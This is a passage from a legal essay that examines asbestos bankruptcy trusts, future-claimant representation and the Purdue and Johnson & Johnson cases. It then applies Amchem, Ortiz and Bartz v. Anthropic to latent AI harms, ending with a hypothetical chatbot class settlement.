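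Bankruptcy is often slow as well. Francis McGovern, who held court appointments in many of the major cases, wrote in 2003 that a typical plan took four to six years to confirm. Once a trust is running, most claimants use an expedited process that assigns a fixed value to each disease. According to GAO, 2 or 3 percent choose an individual review. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce Institute for Legal Reform's *Unlocking the Code* presents bankruptcy as an efficient alternative to the ordinary courts. That is often true for people who fall ill after a trust opens, but it was much less true for Manville's early victims, who waited six years for the trust to open and, in many cases, another five for payment.

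### Who speaks for future claimants

*The Future Claims Representative in Mass Tort Bankruptcy* (Tung, 2000) calls the representative "an agent without a principal". Ordinary clients can question their lawyer or hire another one, but future claimants do not choose their representative and cannot monitor the negotiations, in which every other party wants a deal. Tung quotes Smith's description of Manville's representative as more a broker between the other parties than a defender of future victims.

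The statute requires a court to appoint the representative but gives little guidance on how to choose one. This became a serious problem in "prepackaged" bankruptcies, in which a company negotiates its plan and collects votes before it files, because the company can hire the future claims representative it will bargain with. J.T. Thorpe, an asbestos company, filed in October 2002 and won approval in less than three months. By the time future claimants had a representative, most of the company's assets were already in trusts for the clients of major plaintiffs' lawyers.

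Defenders of the system can point to advantages over class settlements. Tung himself thought bankruptcy had the better record up to 2000. The representative works only for future claimants and still has a say over the payment percentage after the trust opens. Judges can also reject bad plans, as one did in the bankruptcy of ACandS, an asbestos company, because the plan discriminated between present and future claimants.

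But a single representative may not be enough, because future mesothelioma victims compete for the same money as people who will develop mild scarring. In 1997, a commission that Congress created to review bankruptcy law recognised that the Constitution might require more than one representative. Elizabeth Gibson, a law professor, later saw a tension between the usual practice of appointing one and the Supreme Court's demand for separate representation in *Amchem* and *Ortiz*. Courts have occasionally required more than one. In the Imerys Talc bankruptcy, a court required a separate representative for claimants against the Italian company in the group, according to ABI's *§ 524(g)*, a collection of case summaries from the American Bankruptcy Institute.

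Present claimants' lawyers have more continuity and more power. Dixon and colleagues found one plaintiffs' firm represented at 15 of the 26 largest trusts. Motley Rice, the later firm of *Amchem* negotiator Ronald Motley, was represented at eight. These lawyers' experience is useful, but it also makes an independent representative for future claimants more important. Courts could reduce the conflict by choosing this representative before serious bargaining starts, without relying on the company's nominee.

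### Inflated and inconsistent claims

Every payment on an invalid claim leaves less money for later victims. Business groups argue that secrecy makes such claims easy to file, because a claimant can describe one work history to a trust and another to a court. In *Kananian v. Lorillard Tobacco Company*, an Ohio case, documents from several trusts gave accounts of a man's asbestos exposure that contradicted each other and his lawsuit.

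The GAO investigation produced evidence for both sides. Fifty of the 52 sets of trust procedures it reviewed required audits, and no trust official who described an audit reported finding fraud. But each trust checked claims mainly against its own criteria, which is a poor way to catch someone who gives different trusts conflicting accounts. The trial lawyers' association said in *GAO Deals Major Blow to Asbestos Manufacturers* (2011) that the report had vindicated the trusts. The Institute for Legal Reform, an affiliate of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, said in *GAO Report Confirms Asbestos Bankruptcy Trust System Is Broken* that the same report confirmed a "shroud of secrecy".

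The Manville trust's history shows that weak claims can be a problem even without proven fraud. In the late 1990s the trust checked X-rays and rejected or downgraded thousands of claims. Claimants challenged the programme in court, and after a settlement in 1999, non-cancer filings rose sharply. They fell again after the trust adopted stricter medical and exposure rules in 2002.

Disclosure might help, but it would expose claimants' private information. The *Furthering Asbestos Claim Transparency (FACT) Act of 2015*, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would have made trusts publish claimants' names and exposure histories every quarter, but it did not become law. Trust officials say they already answer valid subpoenas and that broader requests waste victims' money. One trust told GAO it had spent $1 million on lawyers over a single demand for all its records. Courts and trusts could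 address the inconsistency without publishing anyone's name by comparing work histories confidentially.

### Purdue, Johnson & Johnson and the limits of bankruptcy

Bankruptcy normally protects only the company or person that files, but a company's owners and insurers may refuse to contribute to a trust unless they are also protected from lawsuits. In asbestos cases, Section 524(g) lets courts extend this protection to people and businesses with certain links to the bankrupt company, including its owners, managers and insurers. The court must find the protection fair to future claimants, given what these parties contribute.

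The Supreme Court refused to extend such protection to other kinds of cases in *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024). Members of the Sackler family, who owned the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin, had offered up to $6 billion towards a settlement in return for a release from opioid claims, including those of people who had not agreed to the release. The justices held, by five votes to four, that the Bankruptcy Code did not authorise this. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, noted that Congress had made an exception for asbestos alone. Teaching materials from the American College of Bankruptcy also say that the asbestos provision expressly permits some of these releases.

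Justice Brett Kavanaugh reasonably warned in dissent that the decision would deprive victims of a settlement worth billions. But in November 2025 a bankruptcy judge approved a new plan worth about $7.4 billion, which released the Sacklers only from the claims of people who consented. Consent is much harder to obtain for latent harm, because future claimants cannot agree to a release before they know they will have a claim.

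Johnson & Johnson tried to get the benefits of bankruptcy without filing for it itself. About 38,000 people had sued the company, alleging that its talc powder had caused cancer, in many cases because it contained asbestos. In 2021 the company used a procedure known as the "Texas two-step." It divided a subsidiary in two, put the talc liabilities into a new company called LTL Management, and had only LTL file for bankruptcy. The rest of the business agreed to fund LTL's payments to victims.

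According to *Designing Designer Bankruptcy*, this design spares the healthy business the cost of bankruptcy and lets a future claims representative take part in the talks from the start. But victims own no stock in the healthy business, and its managers can pay dividends that weaken its ability to fund the settlement. Meanwhile, victims who need money for treatment cannot sue.

In January 2023 the Third Circuit rejected LTL's first bankruptcy filing, ruling that LTL was not in financial distress because the funding agreement gave it access to about $61.5 billion. LTL filed again in April with an offer of $8.9 billion, and a judge dismissed that case in July for essentially the same reason. Manville had also been solvent, but its expected claims threatened to exceed its assets.

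Johnson & Johnson tried a third time in Texas in 2024, through a company called Red River Talc. It reported that 83 percent of claimants supported the plan, above the 75 percent threshold. In March 2025 Judge Christopher Lopez rejected the plan because of serious problems with the voting and because it released too many parties that were not bankrupt. Johnson & Johnson did not appeal and returned to the ordinary courts, where tens of thousands of cases were still pending in early 2026. Without a new settlement, a woman who used the powder for years and develops ovarian cancer in 2040 will have no trust to apply to, but she will be able to sue Johnson & Johnson, which can probably pay.

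## What legal scholars take from these cases for AI harms

Legal scholars have written very little about how *Amchem* and *Ortiz* would apply to AI harms that take years to appear. Those who draw on the asbestos cases usually borrow *Amchem*'s predominance test, or the relaxed rules that helped asbestos victims prove which companies had caused their illness. Research on AI companies that could not pay for all the damage they cause addresses a problem that also arose in the asbestos bankruptcies, but most of it comes from the economics of liability.

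One reason for the gap may be that most injury suits against AI companies concern harm people have already suffered. These cases may be hard to prove, but nobody has to predict who the victims will be. In August 2025 the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot had encouraged him. OpenAI responded that it had tested the model thoroughly before release. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites six similar complaints from November and December 2025 over suicides or killings.

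### Predominance and *Bartz v. Anthropic*

Authors and artists have brought many class actions against companies that trained AI models on their work. Some legal writers argue that *Amchem* rules out most of these classes if they seek actual damages, meaning compensation for each copyright owner's proven loss. Each owner would have to show that the company used a particular work and that the use cost them money. One illustrator may have lost commissions to an image generator, while another's pictures may have had no effect on the generator. These writers compare the owners to the asbestos workers in *Amchem*, whose exposures differed too much for a single class.

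In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a judge certified a class. Authors had sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, for downloading millions of pirated books. Anthropic objected that it would be very difficult to work out which books it had taken and who owned them. Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote in the *Order on Class Certification* (2025) that the wrong would be "straightforward to prove" for the whole class. The plaintiffs proposed to match each file to a copyright through its ISBN, the standard number for published books, and Anthropic had used similar methods to catalogue its own collection.

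But Alsup kept the class narrow. It covered two pirate libraries, left out a third, and included only books whose copyrights the owners had registered in time. Those owners can seek statutory damages, which are set within a range per work and don't require proof of a loss. *Bartz* is therefore compatible with the argument about actual damages. It also shows that an easily defined class can exclude the many writers who never register their work, which costs $65 with a standard application.

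The case settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of 482,460 books. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reported in its *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (20 July 2026) that owners had claimed 91.3 percent of the books. The administrator had delivered notices covering 99.5 percent of them, which would have been impossible for the asbestos class. Writer Beware's blog post for authors, *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), recorded three notices of appeal in August. Two came from lawyers disputing fees, and the third came from a class member whose objections included the exclusion of unregistered books.

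The *Bartz* release is much narrower than the one in *Amchem*. Class members gave up claims about Anthropic's past downloading and copying of their books. They kept claims about anything its models had produced, and about any conduct on or after 25 August 2025. According to the Authors Guild, a judge in 2011 rejected a settlement over Google's book-scanning project partly because it released future claims. The *Bartz* release may still affect losses that appear later. If an author's sales fall in 2030 because of copying in 2022, the author has probably given up the claim about the copying itself, but at least knew about the copying when deciding whether to accept the money.

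Another obstacle for people exposed to a risk but not yet harmed is *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), in which the U.S. Supreme Court held that every class member needs a concrete injury to recover damages. TransUnion's credit files had wrongly flagged people as possible terrorists, and those whose files the company had never sent to anyone could not recover. *Amchem* had left open whether healthy people could sue over asbestos exposure, and *TransUnion* makes it harder to argue that they can. In 2025 the Court agreed to decide whether a damages class may include uninjured members, then dismissed the case without ruling on the question.

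### When one algorithm affects many people

A diffuse harm is spread over many people and is often small or hard to prove for any one of them. Some scholars of civil procedure argue that AI will make group lawsuits over such harms easier in some cases and harder in others. In 2011 the Supreme Court rejected a class of women who accused Walmart of discrimination, partly because many different managers had decided their pay and promotions. If a single algorithm had made those decisions, the women could have tested it for bias. A chatbot can make a group lawsuit harder, because it may give every customer different advice, even when they ask the same question.

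Lawmakers can influence which effect is stronger. A class is easier to certify if the alleged wrong happened before the conversations diverged, for example when the company trained the model. It is easier still if the law bans using a tool on someone, regardless of the result. A job applicant sued the pharmacy chain CVS on this theory, alleging that an AI assessment of video interviews was a banned lie detector test.

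The example most relevant to latent harm involves a cancer-screening tool with a badly designed algorithm. Some patients learn years later that it missed their tumours. If the company kept their data, experts could run it through a better algorithm to find the patients whose cancer that algorithm would have caught. Finding this out usually requires a separate expert opinion for every patient. A court would still have to decide whether an earlier diagnosis would have helped each patient, and judges have often resisted statistical evidence of this kind.

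Sometimes the evidence can establish harm only to a group. A content moderation system might wrongly remove more posts by Black users than by others, and statistics could reveal the difference without identifying which removals were wrongful. The same scholars suggest that a class action could provide a remedy for the whole group. Asbestos trusts, by contrast, pay individuals who submit a diagnosis and evidence of exposure.

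### Proving what caused the harm

Scholars also disagree about whether victims of AI should have to prove that the developer was careless. Under negligence law, a company pays if its failure to take reasonable care caused the injury, while under strict liability it pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, mostly defends negligence, while Gabriel Weil, another law professor, favours strict liability.

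According to Ramakrishnan, one of Weil's arguments for strict liability is that victims would not have to prove that better precautions would have prevented their injuries. Suppose a chatbot gives someone dangerous advice, and the victim proves that the developer skipped some safety tests. Under negligence law, the victim must also prove that the tests would have prevented the injury, perhaps because the developer would have delayed the release or added safeguards. This may be very difficult, because nobody can trace the advice back through the inner workings of the model.

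Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the proof of causation when the ordinary rules would defeat a whole category of deserving claims. The best-known example is DES, a drug given to pregnant women that caused cancer in some of their daughters years later. Courts allowed daughters who could not identify the manufacturer to recover from several companies in proportion to each company's market share. Asbestos is the most important example in practice, because cancer victims could rarely prove which company's fibres had made them ill. Strong evidence of carelessness can also persuade a judge to let a jury decide a case with weak evidence of causation.

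The asbestos precedent is of limited help for latent AI harms because causation may be harder to prove. A worker with mesothelioma could usually show that asbestos had caused the disease, but had difficulty showing which manufacturer was responsible. A chatbot user will often know which company ran the chatbot, but may be unable to show that it caused an illness ten years later. Strict liability would not solve this problem, because the victim would still have to prove that the chatbot caused the illness.

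Weil has a stronger argument for latent harms. He says that some AI failures come from behaviour that current science cannot predict or prevent, so a court cannot point to a reasonable precaution that the developer missed. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be negligent, just as a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use. This answer is convincing if the developer knew or should have known about the risk, but much less so if the harm takes a decade to appear and nobody suspected it at release.

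Both systems can also discourage companies from looking for such harms, because a developer that studies its product's long-term effects may produce evidence that victims later use against it. Ramakrishnan compares this to litigation over toxic substances and concludes that lawsuits alone are inadequate and that governments urgently need to regulate advanced AI before harm occurs.

### Damage larger than the company

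Ramakrishnan gives an example in which strict liability encourages recklessness. A developer with assets of less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways. The safer release has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, and the riskier one has a 1 percent chance of causing $5 trillion but is more profitable. Either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so strict liability gives it no financial reason to choose the safer release.

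Suppose the developer is worth $800 billion. Under strict liability, each release has an expected liability cost of $8 billion, or 1 percent of the developer's worth. The expected damage to other people is $10 billion for the safer release and $50 billion for the riskier one. Now suppose that under negligence law, the safer release would give the developer a 25 percent chance of convincing a jury that it took reasonable care, and the riskier one no chance. The expected liability cost of the safer release falls to $6 billion, so the developer would choose the riskier release only if it brought in at least $2 billion more in profit.

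The argument is convincing about incentives, but it offers little to victims. The developer's $800 billion would cover 80% of the damage from a $1 trillion disaster and 16% of the damage from a $5 trillion disaster. If the jury decided that the developer had been careful, the victims would get nothing. Ramakrishnan accepts that some form of strict liability might be better overall, since it compensates victims more fully when the developer can pay. Latency is a further problem because a developer can distribute its profits to shareholders long before the first victim falls ill.

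Other proposals would have AI companies share liability for catastrophic damage or pay into a common fund. The American schemes for nuclear accidents and vaccine injuries are the usual models. If a nuclear accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, every reactor owner contributes. The vaccine fund collects a small tax on each dose. For latent harms, collecting in advance is safer, because some of today's AI companies may no longer exist when the claims arrive. But the vaccine scheme also relies on an official list of injuries, which are presumed to be caused by the vaccine if they appear within a set time. Researchers would need to know which illnesses to include before anyone could write a similar list for AI.

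### A hypothetical chatbot settlement

None of the scholars above has analysed the following hypothetical case. Suppose two million American children use a companion chatbot, a program designed to act as a friend, between 2026 and 2028. Several hundred families sue over harm that has already appeared. Researchers suspect that the chatbot will also cause depression in some users about ten years later, but nobody can tell which ones. In 2028 the developer offers $1 billion to settle every claim, present and future.

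The conflict over adequacy of representation is the same as in *Amchem*. The families who are already suing want large payments now, while the other children need a fund that will still have money in 2038. The two groups would need separate representatives and, after *Ortiz*, probably separate lawyers. Heavy and light users might also need separate representation, because the heavy users' claims are likely to be worth more. Parents would make the decision for their children, and a parent with medical bills may prefer money now to protection for the child at 22.

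**Notice.** The developer could email every account holder and would probably reach far more of the class than the asbestos companies did. Some emails would still not reach the right people, because children lie about their age and borrow other people's accounts. The harder problem, as in *Amchem*, is that even a careful parent cannot judge whether the payment for a possible future illness is fair. A right to leave the settlement after a diagnosis would help, as would a second chance to opt out at 18. Without either, a user who falls ill in 2038 could make Stephenson's argument about the Agent Orange settlement.

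The children used the same product, but *Amchem* held that shared exposure was not enough to satisfy the predominance requirement. Their conversations, ages and family circumstances would differ. The class would be stronger if it challenged a single design decision, such as training the chatbot to discourage children from ending a conversation. A judge could also certify a class on that question alone and leave each child's injury for later, an approach some writers recommend for AI copyright cases. Even then, *TransUnion* might prevent children who are still healthy from seeking damages.

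Causation would divide the class more than anything else. Suppose 10 percent of these children would develop depression by their twenties anyway, and the chatbot raises the figure to 11 percent. That means 220,000 cases instead of 200,000. A good study might prove that the chatbot caused the extra 20,000, but any one person with depression would have only a 9 percent chance of being among them. Civil courts normally require proof that the defendant more likely than not caused the injury, so all 220,000 people could lose if they sued separately.

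A developer worth $300 billion could not use the limited fund route, because it can pay far more than $1 billion. A start-up worth $200 million might meet the first condition in *Ortiz*, since the claims would exceed its assets. But its owners would then have to give up the business, which Fibreboard's owners tried to keep.

The start-up could try to set up a trust by filing for bankruptcy, but section 524(g) applies only to asbestos. A judge might still appoint a future claims representative, as Manville's judge did. The court's power to bind children who were not yet ill would be much less certain. After *Purdue*, the court could not protect the start-up's investors from lawsuits by people who had not agreed to release them.

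A larger developer could create a similar fund through a class settlement. If each of the 20,000 people harmed had losses of $50,000, the $1 billion would cover those losses exactly, ignoring present claims, running costs and investment returns. But the fund's administrators could not distinguish these people from the other 200,000 with depression. If the fund paid everyone equally, each person would receive about $4,500, and those whom the chatbot had harmed would recover only 9 percent of their losses.

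Usage logs could help the fund target its payments much better. Suppose they show that all the extra cases occurred among the 500,000 heaviest users. About 50,000 of that group would have developed depression anyway, so the fund would pay 70,000 people roughly $14,300 each. The logs would also spare claimants the need to remember their exposure decades later, as asbestos workers often had to. But depression would still lack the distinctive link to one cause that mesothelioma has to asbestos. It is more like lung cancer in asbestos workers who smoked, where the exposure may be well documented but the cause is still in doubt.

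The developer could avoid most of these difficulties by following *Bartz* and settling only the claims over harm that has already appeared. It would pay less for this limited release, and the other children would keep their right to sue. Either way, someone would have to preserve the logs for decades, which conflicts with the usual privacy advice to delete children's data. If families downloaded the model and ran it on their own computers, the developer might have no logs to preserve. Ramakrishnan identifies a similar problem with cyberattacks, where victims find it harder to prove which model an attacker used if anyone can download it.
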